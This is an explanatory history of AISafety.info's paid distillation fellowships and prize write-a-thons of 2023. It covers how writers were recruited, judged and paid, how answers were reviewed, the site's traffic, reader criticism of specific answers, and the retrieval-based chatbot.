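# AISafety.info's distillation fellowships and write-a-thons, 2022–2024

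## The AISafety.info site and why it began paying writers

AISafety.info is a website of short answers to questions about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started the project, and volunteers built it. In 2023 the team began paying people to write for the site. Its Distillation Fellowships were three-month remote jobs writing and editing answers, and its write-a-thons were three-day online events with cash prizes. "Distillation" here means rewriting scattered or technical material as a short, clear explanation for people who have not read the originals.

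The project's older name, Stampy, is a joke about an imaginary AI that cares only about collecting stamps. Some people warned the team that serious readers would dismiss Stampy, so the developers made a more sober version of the same site at Alignment.Wiki and later moved to aisafety.info.

### How the site works

In *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023), the post that announced the first paid round, the organisers complained that most lists of frequently asked questions are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to answer it. They designed the site to avoid both problems. A visitor first sees a few example questions. Clicking one opens its answer in place and brings up related questions, which open the same way. The browser address records which questions are open, so a reader can copy it to share the same view with someone else.

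A visitor with a specific question can type it into a search box. The search is semantic, which means it uses a language model to match questions by meaning, so the visitor need not guess the stored wording. If no answer exists, the visitor can ask the editors for one. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), the first round-up of new answers from the fellowship, the team promised that one of its paid writers would take up such requests. Each answer also has an edit button that opens its Google Doc, where readers can point out mistakes or unclear passages.

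Written answers cover only the common questions. To answer the rest, the team worked on a chatbot that searches a database of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and summarises what it finds, with citations. The team released a prototype at the end of 2023, which markov (2023) announced in *AI Safety Chatbot*.

The opening-questions design did not work well for everyone. In October 2023 the organisers asked readers of two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum, for feedback in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*. One reader found that closing a question left open all the questions that had appeared beneath it. The page became increasingly cluttered, and the reader could clear it only by editing the address and reloading, or by clicking the logo. The reader also could not tell which question had led to which. A team member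 agreed that this was confusing and said a change was already planned. The problem was central to the design, because a reader lost among open questions is not much better off than one scrolling through a very long FAQ.

### The people

*Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*, AISafety.info's funding application from autumn 2023, gives the fullest account of who did what. It lists Miles as quality control manager. Steven Kaas led the paid writers and worked on ways to keep the answers accurate and engaging. The community manager, who goes by the handle plex, had more than ten years' experience running communities and had, in the team's words, been "the glue holding the project together" for two and a half years. Chris Canal, who had a background in software management and machine learning, was to lead the developers and use data on visitors' behavior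 to improve the site.

Two other people appear often in the public posts. The writer markov posted the monthly round-ups of new answers and the chatbot announcement. Siao, who posts as leillustrations, ran the write-a-thons of August and October 2023. Bylines don't reliably show who did what, since team members also posted through a shared account named Stampy. Miles posted the EA Forum copy of the first fellowship announcement, as robertskmiles, on 17 February 2023, although plex handled much of the day-to-day organising. The work took place on Miles's Discord server, a group chat open to anyone, and on GitHub and Google Docs.

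### The volunteer stage

Volunteers had been working on the FAQ since about 2020. In 2022 the project ran on unpaid work. Contributors wrote questions and answers on a wiki, and the site took its text from there. The fellowships and prize events all came later, in 2023. The organisers referred to a "first cohort" of fellows that February, and they counted the October write-a-thon as their third, after those in June and August.

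Some of the answers came from EA NTNU, the effective altruism student group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money). In the academic year 2021–22, one of the group's small project teams wrote answers for the wiki. Its four students, all new to AI, each spent three hours a week on it for six weeks, or about 72 hours in total. They reported that writing for a real audience made learning about alignment more engaging, and the developers added features after watching how the students used the software.

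Per Ivar Friborg, who wrote up the project for the EA Forum, recommended it to other student groups as one with a good track record. The evidence for this is thin. Four volunteers enjoyed the work and felt they had learned more, and Friborg concluded that anyone willing to learn could do the same. Their experience doesn't show whether the answers were good, which matters more for a public reference site.

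The team also planned a monthly series of posts to collect questions. In the November 2022 post, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, Miles (2022) invited EA Forum readers to ask anything about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Readers could ask without first searching for an existing answer, but Miles asked them to post one question per comment. People who answered were asked to be kind, to link to any existing answer on the site, and to consider writing a little more broadly than the question required, because the team planned to reuse the replies. Everyone who posted had to agree to the reuse.

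The threads drew the kind of question the site was meant to answer. The first commenter in November asked why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind did not slow down their other research if they were worried enough to employ safety teams. Another commenter suggested a form for asking questions anonymously. plex liked the idea, and a later thread included such a form.

Questions were easier to get than finished answers. In the same post, Miles told readers that the site was not yet ready to send to all their friends and that the team wanted editors to get it there. Three months later the team had money to hire some, because Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, had approached it and offered to pay for a fellowship. The organisers did not explain why they favoured paying people over using volunteers. Most likely, a donor came along when the team already knew it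 needed editors.

Friborg made a general argument against paying volunteers, though it was not about AISafety.info. Citing research on motivation by Deci and colleagues, Friborg held that rewards people expect, such as prizes, weaken their own motivation, while thanks and useful feedback tend to strengthen it. Friborg therefore expected writing competitions with cash prizes to improve the results of a single event but reduce unpaid contributions later. If that is right, prizes are a risk for a project that depends on volunteers. A fellowship is somewhat different, since a monthly wage pays for full-time work that few volunteers could afford to do for free.

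### The theory of change

*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* sets out a theory of change, an account of how an activity should lead to the result its organisers want. It starts from the difficulty of guiding newcomers to the right part of the AI safety field. Doing this well takes a lot of hard-to-find knowledge, so the people who have it spend time giving directions, and newcomers who never meet one of them may get poor directions or none.

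The solution was a single website that anyone could send to almost anybody. It would have an introduction for curious beginners, replies to objections for sceptics, and a way into research or other projects for people who wanted to help. It would also host reference pages that the team kept up to date, including an overview of what each organisation in the field was working on and an index of relevant videos. People who used to guide newcomers would save time and more newcomers would arrive well prepared, so the field would make more progress.

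The second route to impact was through the writers. The organisers thought writing answers would be a good way for aspiring researchers to enter the field, as they would learn alongside others, get feedback and be motivated by a large audience. Siao used this idea when recruiting for the second write-a-thon. In *Join AISafety.info's Writing & Editing Hackathon (Aug 25-28) (Prizes to be won!)*, leillustrations and Stampy (2023) described the work as "legitimate peripheral participation", a term from education research for learning a craft by doing small but real parts of it. Entrants did not need much technical knowledge.

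These two aims can conflict. An organiser who cares most about the site will want the most experienced writers available, while one who cares most about training will want people who still have a lot to learn. Anyone who copies the programme has to decide which aim takes priority, because the choice affects whom to admit and how much editing to plan for.

Serving everyone with one site also proved difficult in practice. After the soft launch, a self-described non-expert read the introductory section as a newcomer would. Its opening statement was that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and the reader asked what they were capable of. The next sentences, on superhuman skill and human extinction, seemed likely to lose anyone who did not already know the basics. A team member accepted the criticism and explained that a text for all audiences can leave gaps in its reasoning, run too long,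 or cover too little to serve as an overview. The FAQ format had the same problem, but clickable questions are less help within a single answer. The team member's remedy was to add more text and more links.

The last step, from better-informed people to a better outcome, is the hardest to check. The team believed that a wider understanding of AI risk would help under many assumptions about how AI develops. But AISafety.info's funding application also described how the project could do harm. The views common among AI safety researchers might be wrong. Or readers might become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to make safe, and some might act on that belief. Counting answers or visitors would not reveal either problem.

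### Why not another writing contest?

Other groups had already offered money for explanations of AI safety. In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters, and a second scheme offered the same sum for materials aimed at the public. A student group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest for distillations, with prizes of up to $2,500.

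Under the fellowship announcement, a reader asked whether the first two contests had inspired the fellowship and whether people thought they had succeeded. A team member replied that the contests had not inspired it, but did not say whether they had succeeded. As far as the team member knew, the contests had no clear outlet for what entrants produced. AISafety.info had been building its platform for three years, and Miles could send large numbers of people to it once the content was good enough.

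An answer written for AISafety.info has a page, an editor and links from related questions, whereas a contest organiser who receives fifty good essays still has to find somewhere to publish them and someone to keep them up to date. It was not yet clear, though, how large an audience the site would have. In autumn 2023, before the full launch on Miles's YouTube channel, Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors over the previous 30 days and warned that little could be inferred from the figure about the longer term.

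The team was still open to prizes. It announced its own write-a-thon four months after the exchange, and by October it had held three. These differed from the earlier contests mainly in what happened to the work afterwards, but also in that strong entrants might go on to a fellowship.

### Timeline

AISafety.info's guide for participants treated "write-a-thon", "hackathon" and "distillation hackathon" as names for the same kind of prize event. In August, Siao told entrants to expect another event in September, but the third took place in October, as leillustrations and Stampy (2023) announced in *Join AISafety.info's Distillation Hackathon (Oct 6-9th)*. At the soft launch, the organisers planned a third fellowship, if money and volunteers' time allowed.

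| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2020 | Volunteers start work on the FAQ |
| Academic year 2021–22 | Students at EA NTNU write answers for the wiki |
| 1 November 2022 | Miles opens a question thread on the EA Forum |
| 17 February 2023 | Miles announces the first Distillation Fellowship on the EA Forum |
| 6 March 2023 | Applications for the first fellowship close |
| 7 April 2023 | The team posts its first monthly round-up of new answers |
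| 3 June 2023 | The team announces the first write-a-thon and the second fellowship |
| 16–18 June 2023 | First write-a-thon |
| 3 July–2 October 2023 | Second Distillation Fellowship |
| 25–28 August 2023 | Second write-a-thon |
| 5 October 2023 | Soft launch on LessWrong and the EA Forum |
| 6–9 October 2023 | Third write-a-thon |
| 22 December 2023 | The team releases its chatbot prototype |

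## How writers were recruited, tested and paid

### The first fellowship

Applicants for the first Distillation Fellowship had to do some of the work before they were selected. Under the terms in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, they joined Miles's Discord server, signed up to the editing team and read two pages of guidance. They then had until 6 March 2023, about two and a half weeks after the announcement, to write new answers or improve existing ones. They listed this work on an application form, which they could start early and keep updating. The published procedure did not include a CV, a degree requirement or an interview.

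The organisers offered applicants two optional kinds of support: weekly onboarding calls and a virtual office for people who liked to work in company. Anyone could suggest changes to any document. Applicants could ask for permission to edit the documents they were writing directly, and could earn the right to edit all of them. Those available for only part of the period could tell the organisers, who promised to consider this when choosing among applicants.

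Up to five people would each receive $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. The organisers wanted people who consistently wrote good questions and answers and gave other writers useful feedback. They also looked for initiative, such as running co-working sessions, joining discussions about the editorial guidelines or helping other applicants get started.

There were at most five places, so applicants who helped rivals write better strengthened their own competition. The organisers therefore gave credit for helping. For example, they told applicants that volunteering for the Discord role that answers feedback requests would count in their favour. Judging only finished articles would have discouraged this work, which a team of editors needs.

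The trial was unpaid and favoured people with free time. Someone who could give it two full weeks had more chances to write, comment and organise than an equally good editor with a job. The team got usable drafts from the trial, including from people it did not hire. The criteria rewarded what applicants could already do after a fortnight's practice, which prioritised the quality of the site over training as many newcomers as possible.

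### How EigenKarma weighed feedback

The organisers relied partly on EigenKarma, an experimental voting system, to judge who gave good feedback. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development, a group in which plex was also active, built the system. Someone who received a helpful comment on Discord could react to it with a stamp, which counted as a vote for its author.

*EigenKarma*, a post introducing the prototype, describes a system that gives each user a personal network of trust, built from that user's own votes. Voting for someone adds a little trust in that person, and some of this trust passes on to the people that person has voted for, and so on. When a user looks up somebody's score, the system adds up the votes from people in the user's network, giving more weight to those the user trusts more. There is no overall total, whereas most websites count every vote equally and give each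 user a single total.

If an organiser has often voted for an experienced editor, and the editor votes for an applicant the organiser has never met, the applicant gets a score from the organiser's point of view. Ten friends of another applicant can trade any number of votes without changing the score the organiser sees, as long as nobody the organiser trusts has voted for any of them. This is useful when applicants have an obvious reason to swap votes.

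The score therefore depends on whose network the calculation starts from. The post suggested that grant-makers could start from a group of researchers in the relevant field and see which candidates scored well. For the fellowship, the existing editors would have been a natural choice, but the organisers did not state whose network they used or how much weight they gave the score.

One reader of the post worried that the system would create gatekeepers, because new users aren't yet trusted and couldn't get their work through. In a fellowship round, this would favor long-standing volunteers over people who arrived because of the announcement. The harm was probably small, since a newcomer could collect stamps within days and the score was only part of the evidence on one criterion.

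Readers also raised a privacy problem, which the project confirmed in its reply. Anyone could open a blank account, vote for one person and see roughly whom that person trusted. An applicant might have used this to work out whose work an organiser rated highly. Development of EigenKarma later mostly stopped, and for the next fellowship the team asked applicants to rank one another.

### Selection by write-a-thon

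The second fellowship ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023 and again paid $2,500 a month for three months. It offered at least five places, compared with at most five in the first round. Fellows were to work full time as remote contractors, though the team thought part-time places would probably be possible. The $7,500 total comes to a little over $14 an hour for thirteen forty-hour weeks, and contractors usually have to cover their own taxes and insurance. That is low pay for a technical writer in an expensive city, but it goes further in cheaper places, where remote work allowed the team to recruit.

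The main change was that a three-day write-a-thon replaced the open-ended trial. The team held it on 16–18 June with Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs research hackathons, and Kaas led it. The team then chose fellows mainly for writing good articles and helping with other people's. According to AISafety.info's participants' guide, members of the first fellowship could apply for the second without entering the write-a-thon, presumably because the team already knew their work. Entrants could also compete for the prizes without applying for a fellowship.

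Participants had 72 hours to write, from 7:00 UTC on Friday 16 June to 7:00 UTC on Monday. Each article usually had one main author, who submitted it and had the final say over its contents during the event. Other people could comment and suggest changes. Main authors registered their documents in a shared table so that two people would not unknowingly write the same answer. The team allowed joint entries but warned that they made it harder to tell who deserved the credit.

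The June format made applicants easier to compare because everyone had the same deadline and the same short list of suggested questions. In the first round, one person might have spent two weeks on the trial and another a few evenings, so the organisers had to guess how much of the difference in their work was due to ability. The June test was still far from standardised, since entrants could choose other questions or propose their own, and could work for as many of the 72 hours as they liked. They could also have a language model write the first draft, if they said so and took responsibility for its mistakes. The team still had to decide whether a neat explanation of an easy idea was better than a rough explanation of a difficult one.

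The event also produced evidence about how people worked together. The submission form asked each entrant to rank the people who had been most helpful in editing their articles. Fellowship applicants also ranked the people they would most like to work with. Someone who had submitted only one article, or none, could still apply on the strength of having helped others, so good editors who wrote slowly were still eligible. The people who received help are in the best position to judge it, but a few friends could easily put one another at the top of their lists, and a plain ranking lacks EigenKarma's protection against that.

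Parents of small children and people who work at weekends would have found it hard to spend much time on the three-day test. It would also have disadvantaged careful writers who need a week to understand a subject, even though the fellowship itself gave writers three months. The introductory call took place at 17:00 UTC on Friday, which is 10 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. The team tentatively scheduled a second call for people who missed the first, but at the same hour on Saturday, which was no more convenient for applicants in East Asia.

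People who couldn't make the dates could use any other unbroken three-day period between the announcement and the event. This solved scheduling conflicts but didn't help much with collaboration, because someone writing a week early would find few other entrants online, and would have fewer chances to help them and be named on their lists. An organiser who wants comparable work from busy people could instead cap the number of hours and let entrants spread them over a fortnight, though fewer people would then be working at the same time.

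The timetable after the event was also tight. Applications closed on 22 June, the team provisionally planned to decide on them by 29 June, and the fellowship began on 3 July. A successful applicant might therefore have had four days' notice of a full-time job, which is manageable for a student on summer holiday or somebody between jobs but not for most employees. Deciding earlier would be an easy improvement for anyone copying the scheme.

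### The three events compared

Siao led two more write-a-thons that year, with much the same format and prize money. Neither led straight into a fellowship.

| | June | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2023 | 16–18 June | 25–28 August | 6–9 October |
| Led by | Kaas, with Apart Research | Siao | Siao |
| Other three-day window | Yes, before the event | Yes, up to the closing date | Yes, up to the closing date |
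| One person in charge of each entry | Encouraged, but joint entries allowed | Encouraged | Not specified in the announcement |
| Top four prizes | $1,000, $600, $300, $100 | $1,000, $600, $300, $100 | $1,000, $600, $300, $100 |
| Fifth prize of $200 | Random serious entry | Random serious entrant | Most helpful participant |
| Link to a fellowship | Main basis for choosing the second cohort | Counted towards any future application | Basis for applying to future fellowships |

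The June, August and October events each lasted 72 hours and ended at 7:00 UTC on a Monday. June looks a day shorter because its listed dates leave out the last morning.

The team first planned the August event for around 11 August and changed the date before announcing it, but some people had already heard the old date elsewhere. Under the post by Siao (2023), the team apologised to anyone who had planned around it and said they could still enter early.

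leillustrations and Stampy gave much less notice for the October event, announcing it on the evening of 1 October, less than five days before it began. Entrants could again choose their own three days, but only from that week, and the suggested dates were the 2nd to the 5th. The linked schedule still had August's dates until a reader noticed and the team corrected them. With so little warning, the event was most likely to reach people who already followed the project. That matters little if the aim is to get more answers written, but it makes the event a poor way to find new fellowship candidates.

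Write-a-thons also became more important for getting a paid fellowship. In August, Siao told entrants that their contributions would count towards applications for any fellowships the team might run later. By October, taking part in a write-a-thon had become the basis for applying, although the team had not yet opened a third round.

### What the prizes rewarded

Each event offered $2,200 in prizes. In June the team described the top four prizes as going to the best entries, but it tentatively decided to judge each person on all the documents they had written as main author and on what other main authors said about their help. Nobody could win more than one prize. In August and October the team's wording matched the June rule. It spoke of the top four "contributors" and said it would judge them on good articles and valuable edits to other people's drafts.

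This way of judging discourages people from splitting their work into many thin articles to win several prizes. It also makes the result harder to predict, because the team did not publish how much an edit counted relative to an article. An entrant short of time could not tell whether to finish a second answer or improve someone else's.

Under one of its two rules, used in June and August, the fifth prize went to a serious entrant picked at random. A beginner was as likely to win it as a skilled writer who had just missed the top four, so people who expected to lose had a reason to enter. But the prize gave them no reason to do more than the minimum needed to count as "serious", a term the announcements didn't define. The incentive was also small. With twenty people in the draw, each person's chance was worth $10 on average, and it shrank with every new entrant.

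In October the $200 went instead to the participant judged most helpful to others. This rewarded work that a contest for the best article tends to discourage, since helping another entrant takes time from one's own draft. It also fitted what the team wanted from its fellows. But beginners no longer had a realistic chance at a prize, and quiet help is easy to overlook. Someone who explains things in the group chat will probably come to mind before someone who leaves precise comments in a document.

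The announcements don't explain the change. The random prize makes more sense when a programme is short of entrants, because it is aimed at people who are unsure whether to join. Once enough people take part and the drafts need editing, the prize for helpfulness does more good.

### Who took part

The team does not seem to have published the number of entrants or the names of the winners for any of the three events, and no list of either fellowship cohort has been found. This makes it impossible to tell how hard it was to get in, whether the write-a-thon picked better editors than the longer trial had, or how many people $2,200 is likely to attract to a similar event.

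Most public information about the fellows comes from funding applications. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reported in autumn 2023 that the fellows had a wide range of backgrounds and had been working remotely for several months in a group of five to ten. This is consistent with the "at least five" places in the second round, though the team could have filled only the minimum or twice that number.

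One fellow, markov, is identifiable by name. AI Safety Atlas, an educational project, lists markov as its primary author and as a former distillation fellow who wrote explanations of dozens of AI safety concepts. markov followed the career path the organisers had in mind, from writing short answers to leading a larger project in the field. But markov also wrote scripts for AI safety videos at Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, and may well have reached the same position without the fellowship. Determining whether this case was typical would require a follow-up of all the fellows.

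### The third fellowship

In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, posted on 5 October 2023, the team told readers to expect an announcement "soon" about a planned third fellowship, funding permitting. AISafety.info reported that Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for an additional fellowship. The project's donation page also asked for gifts so that the team could continue running fellowships.

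The team appears not to have announced a third fellowship round, most likely because it never held one as an open competition. It could have used new money to keep existing fellows on without advertising, which would have left little public trace. There is also no sign of a write-a-thon in 2024, so the October 2023 event was probably the last.

The project's plans had changed considerably by the time of *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated fundraising appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info that did not mention fellowships or write-a-thons. The team, which described itself as a "skeleton crew", wanted to finish an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. If it raised more money, it hoped to make short videos, translate articles, hold outreach summits and write more articles.

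People who had entered in October partly to qualify for a fellowship therefore seem to have had nothing to apply for. They could still win a prize and see their work used, but the team had presented the event as a way into a paid job before securing the funding for it. It would be safer to confirm the funding first or to advertise only the prizes.

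## How answers were written and checked, and what came out

### From question to published answer

Fellows, volunteers and write-a-thon entrants drafted answers in Google Docs, and only some of those drafts became pages on the site. AISafety.info's guide for participants in the June 2023 write-a-thon describes how a draft became a page.

Writers began by choosing a question. The team suggested a short list, and a longer list on Coda, an online document service, showed the status of every question, such as "Not started" or "Bulletpoint sketch". Writers who wanted a different topic could search the site and open any unfinished draft they found. Those with a new question asked on Discord whether it would suit the site.

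The writer registered in the shared table and left a comment on the document to claim the question. If someone had abandoned an old draft, the new writer could move it below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again. Most answers ran to a few paragraphs with links to outside sources. Writers could leave out links to other answers, which the team was willing to add later.

Writers who used a language model for a first draft marked the draft with a comment. The team advised against using a model without knowing the subject well enough to notice when it made something up, and recommended AlignmentSearch, a tool that looks for answers in writing on AI alignment. Making authors responsible for the model's mistakes relies on their own knowledge, so it gives the least protection with newcomers, whom the programme also hoped to train. Someone learning a topic by writing about it may not notice that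 a fluent draft is wrong, and a later reader then has to catch the mistake.

Those later readers were on Discord, where the writer opened a thread for the article and tagged people who had volunteered to give feedback. Once the article had received a lot of feedback and the writer was highly confident in it, they could tag a reviewer, which was the usual way to get it onto the site. The main author had the final say until the write-a-thon ended. After that, the team could change the text if it published the article.

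The guide doesn't specify what reviewers had to check or whether they needed to know the subject. According to AISafety.info's *What is this site about?*, the content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and try to represent all the major positions where they disagree. A good editor who doesn't know the field can fix an unclear paragraph but is unlikely to notice that a major position is missing.

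Most write-a-thon entries did not reach review. The team told participants that it was mostly not trying to get articles live during the event, and that tagging a reviewer was "very optional". The team did not release the number of entries, which would be a poor guide to the number of published answers anyway, because some entries may have gone live months later after heavy editing and others may still be drafts. Organizers of similar events should record both numbers and how long entries take to be published.

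### What the monthly lists contain

The "New Distillations" posts are the best record of output. The first, in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info*, listed 23 questions for March 2023. AISafety.info listed 26 for April, and AISafety.info (2023) listed 20 for May, plus a separate set on how to help. The July post in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info* listed 16.

| Month in 2023 | Answers listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
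| March | 23 | What is corrigibility? Are corporations superintelligent? |
| April | 26 | What is outer alignment? Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI? |
| May | 20, plus 20 on how to help | Are AIs conscious? What is Redwood Research's strategy? |
| July | 16, plus revisions of older answers | What is a "treacherous turn"? What are the power-seeking theorems? |

The table has 105 entries but only 102 different questions. "Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?" appears in both March and April, and two other March questions appear again in July, presumably because somebody rewrote the answers. The posts are numbered one to four, so the series skipped June, the month of the first write-a-thon.

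The true output could have been higher than 102. The team described the March list as only "some of the questions" it had answered, and the lists leave out most revision work. In July, for example, the writers reported significant work overhauling published answers in response to readers' comments. Counting titles also gives a short definition the same weight as a summary of several research papers.

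By the soft launch on 5 October, the site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. Volunteers had written some of the live answers before the fellowships began, so without a count from early 2023, nobody can work out how many the paid writers added. The drafts suggest that finishing answers was a bigger constraint than finding questions, although some may have been little more than a title.

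The "How can I help?" answers met a more immediate need. AI risk was in the news in spring 2023, and the team reported that the usual sources of advice, such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, were getting overwhelmed. AISafety.info therefore published 20 linked answers, based mostly on ideas from plex, Linda Linsefors and Severin Seehrich. Readers started with a general question and followed links to the page that best fitted their situation. There were pages for software engineers, social scientists, donors, people who wanted to help without changing their lives, and people who might do better to sort out their lives first.

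This set had a clear purpose and drew on named people who had thought about the subject. It also fit the project's aim of saving experienced people the work of guiding newcomers. But the team does not seem to have reported how many readers acted on the advice.

### How many people visited

In August 2023, in a comment on the July post in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, plex put traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's different addresses. Kaas, replying to the same question, called traffic "pretty low". That autumn, in the comments on AISafety.info's funding application, Kaas reported 15,000 visitors over a 30-day period, excluding those from the soft launch. Traffic had not necessarily fallen, because the team did not say whether the later figure also combined several addresses. The team had not been trying hard to attract visitors, as it was reworking the front page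 and the answers first.

Both figures count arrivals, so someone who leaves after five seconds counts as much as someone who reads ten answers. One reader, Michaël Trazzi, asked how many visitors went on to get involved in AI safety, and another, Rachel Weinberg, asked how long people stayed, who they were and how the site helped them. The team replied with only visitor numbers. To find out whether visitors learned anything, the team would have had to test them before and after reading, or at least contact some of them later.

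The closest thing to evidence on how visitors read the site is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, for which a team member watched all the available screen recordings of the site's chatbot in use from early June to the beginning of August 2024. Many visitors scrolled briefly and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the reply, but fewer went on to another question. The team member saw this as "a very casual level of interest". Many of the recordings were of developers testing the software, and a recording can't show what a visitor understood. Still, a programme that justifies its costs by visitor numbers should expect a good share of those visits to be very short.

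### What readers found wrong

Some of the most useful criticism came from readers who knew more about a topic than the writer. In August 2023 Thomas Kwa pointed out that the new answer on the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, did not cover mechanistic anomaly detection, which the group had spent about a year on. This is a method for noticing when an AI system produces an output for unusual internal reasons. Kaas made a note on the document and promised an update.

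The answer was supposed to explain the group's research strategy, so this was a serious omission. A generalist who relies on an organisation's best-known publications can easily end up describing what it was doing a year or two earlier, and a reviewer with the same background won't notice. The simplest safeguard is to send the draft to someone at the organisation before publishing it. Such answers also need a date for the next check, because they become outdated much faster than definitions.

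The May answer on polysemantic neurons, units in a neural network that respond to several unrelated things, had a different weakness. A reader asked how polysemanticity differed from superposition. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, which would help explain why single neurons respond to so many things. A team member replied under AISafety.info's post that answers for a mixed audience had to stick to the essentials, then admitted not really knowing whether there was a major difference. They noted the comment for later and invited the reader to edit the documents if a good explanation turned up.

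The writer deserves credit for being honest, which gave readers a chance to help. But researchers had already separated the two ideas, and a short conversation with one of those researchers would probably have settled the matter before publication. The difference can be stated in one sentence, so brevity wasn't the real obstacle.

Expert criticism was sometimes wrong. One example is a long argument over the power-seeking theorems, which are mathematical results about when an AI system would tend to seek power. The theorems use reward functions, which assign a score to each situation the system could be in. For a given reward function, the optimal value of a situation is the highest total reward the system can expect from there. The power of a situation is roughly its optimal value averaged over many reward functions. Being switched off has low power, because the system can achieve few goals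 afterwards.

A reader posting as CarolusRenniusVitellius objected that the answer was wrong to define power as the expected utility of the best behaviour. The reader thought the theorems were about the number of situations a system can reach, and was 85 per cent confident of this after reading two of the three papers listed. Jannes Elstner, who had written the answer, had the better case on the definition, replying with a passage from one of the papers that defines power-seeking by average optimal value.

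The reader then made the stronger point that the theorems describe what happens across a large collection of possible reward functions, but developers do not choose one at random. In a game of up to a million steps, for example, the player might be rewarded for stopping at one particular step. If every step is equally likely to be the rewarded one, the best players will continue for about 500,000 steps on average. But a developer who wants a system that stops at step 436 can simply reward it for stopping there.

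Elstner agreed that this limit applied to the original theorems. Both thought that later work by Victoria Krakovna better supported worries about individual systems, although the reader saw gaps there too. By the end they agreed on most points apart from terminology, and the reader offered to add a short caveat to the document. Such a caveat helps beginners, who could otherwise take the theorems as proof that any advanced AI will seek power. It came out of several long comments, but a specialist who saw the draft could have asked for it in one.

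Beginners noticed other problems. Under the April list in *Stampy’s AI Safety Info*, a reader asked for three to five simple examples in the answer on outer alignment. At the soft launch, the reader who found the introduction too hard for newcomers also complained about the glossary, which the developers had added that spring to help with jargon. It gave every use of a term a dotted underline and a pop-up definition, but the reader wanted only the first use marked. In the comments on *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, a team member promised to pass this on, but pointed out that someone might then see a later use of the term without realising there was a definition.

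Expert review would not have caught these faults, because an expert already knows what "increasingly capable" AI systems can do and may not see that the phrase explains nothing. The team needed to watch a few newcomers read the page, which would have been easy to arrange. LessWrong and the EA Forum were good places to look for factual errors, but many of their readers already knew the arguments.

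The writers had even less control over the navigation, which readers complained was cluttered. One reader also saw questions that seemed unrelated to the one just opened. A team member explained that these might be left over from an earlier click, or related in a way that wasn't obvious, and asked for an example in case it was a bug. Volunteers built the interface in their spare time, while the fellowship money paid for writing, and the team was still looking for someone to lead a redesign. An outside reader was impressed by the amount of material but found the interface too geared to beginners, and made an index by subtopic, published as *AISafety.info the table of content*.

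The team asked for expert help late. In its soft-launch post, when 280 answers were already live, it asked first for reports of factual and logical errors and invited specialists to a call about their own areas. In its funding application that autumn, it still only planned more contact with experts. There is a case for waiting, since experts have little time and a finished text is quicker to judge than a rough one. The site was also still small, so mistakes reached fewer people than they would have after a launch on YouTube. But each specialist could have checked the handful of answers on one subject as the writers finished them, which would also have taught the fellows more.

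### The chatbot and the written answers

The chatbot prototype of December 2023 answered common questions as well as the uncommon ones the team meant it for. AISafety.info explained at the prototype's release that a language model always wrote the first reply, and that human-written answers appeared only as suggested follow-ups, on a darker background.

To build the chatbot, the developers collected books, papers and blog posts about alignment and cut them into short passages. When a visitor asked a question, the software found the passages closest in meaning and gave them to the model, which wrote a reply with citations. Visitors could choose among three levels of difficulty. The citations let readers check claims, but the model could still summarise a source incorrectly, and the team warned that replies might be inaccurate.

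In one of the June 2024 recordings, a visitor typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a generated reply even though the site had a human-written answer. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* suggested that the software should recognise such questions and show the written answer instead. The team seems to have made the change, since AISafety.info's undated help page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* describes a chatbot that gives the human-written answer when there is one and generates a reply only when there isn't. The change mattered because visitors who used the chatbot could otherwise easily miss the fellows' work.

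The recordings also showed some basic faults. A question about whether AI will kill everyone, about as central as any on the site, produced an error message. Another visitor asked whether to expect "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that might alert people before an irreversible one. The human-written answer was a single line, and the reviewer suspected that some of the text was missing. The reviewer found the chatbot's replies to sincere questions from outsiders satisfactory, including its advice to a game programmer in Cape Town who was thinking of moving into AI safety. This was one team member's impression, without scoring or a second opinion.

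### The site since the soft launch

In August 2023 plex explained that the full launch on YouTube would come once Miles was satisfied with the quality. The funding application listed failure to reach that standard as one way the project might not justify its cost. The team does not seem to have announced a full launch since. In an undated appeal for donations, the team, writing as Stampy's AI Safety Info, still listed a video with Miles as unfinished, though this may not have been the launch video. Miles may also have sent viewers to the site without anyone calling it a launch.

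The number of answers has probably grown slowly. The team counted 280 at the soft launch and about 300 in its funding application. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, a later repost, mentions more than 300 other answers. Much of the later work went into presenting the material better. For example, according to EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials*, a contributor reposted the answer on the "no free lunch" theorems in February 2025, after it was first listed in April 2023.

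AISafety.info then published a new introduction. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* dates the early instalments to April and May 2025, about a year and a half after the complaint about the old one. The new version split the argument into at least ten numbered articles, each making one claim, such as "AI may pursue goals" or "AI can win a conflict against us". This left more room to explain each step than a single opening section did. The team asked readers for feedback on each article, so it was still collecting some criticism after publication.

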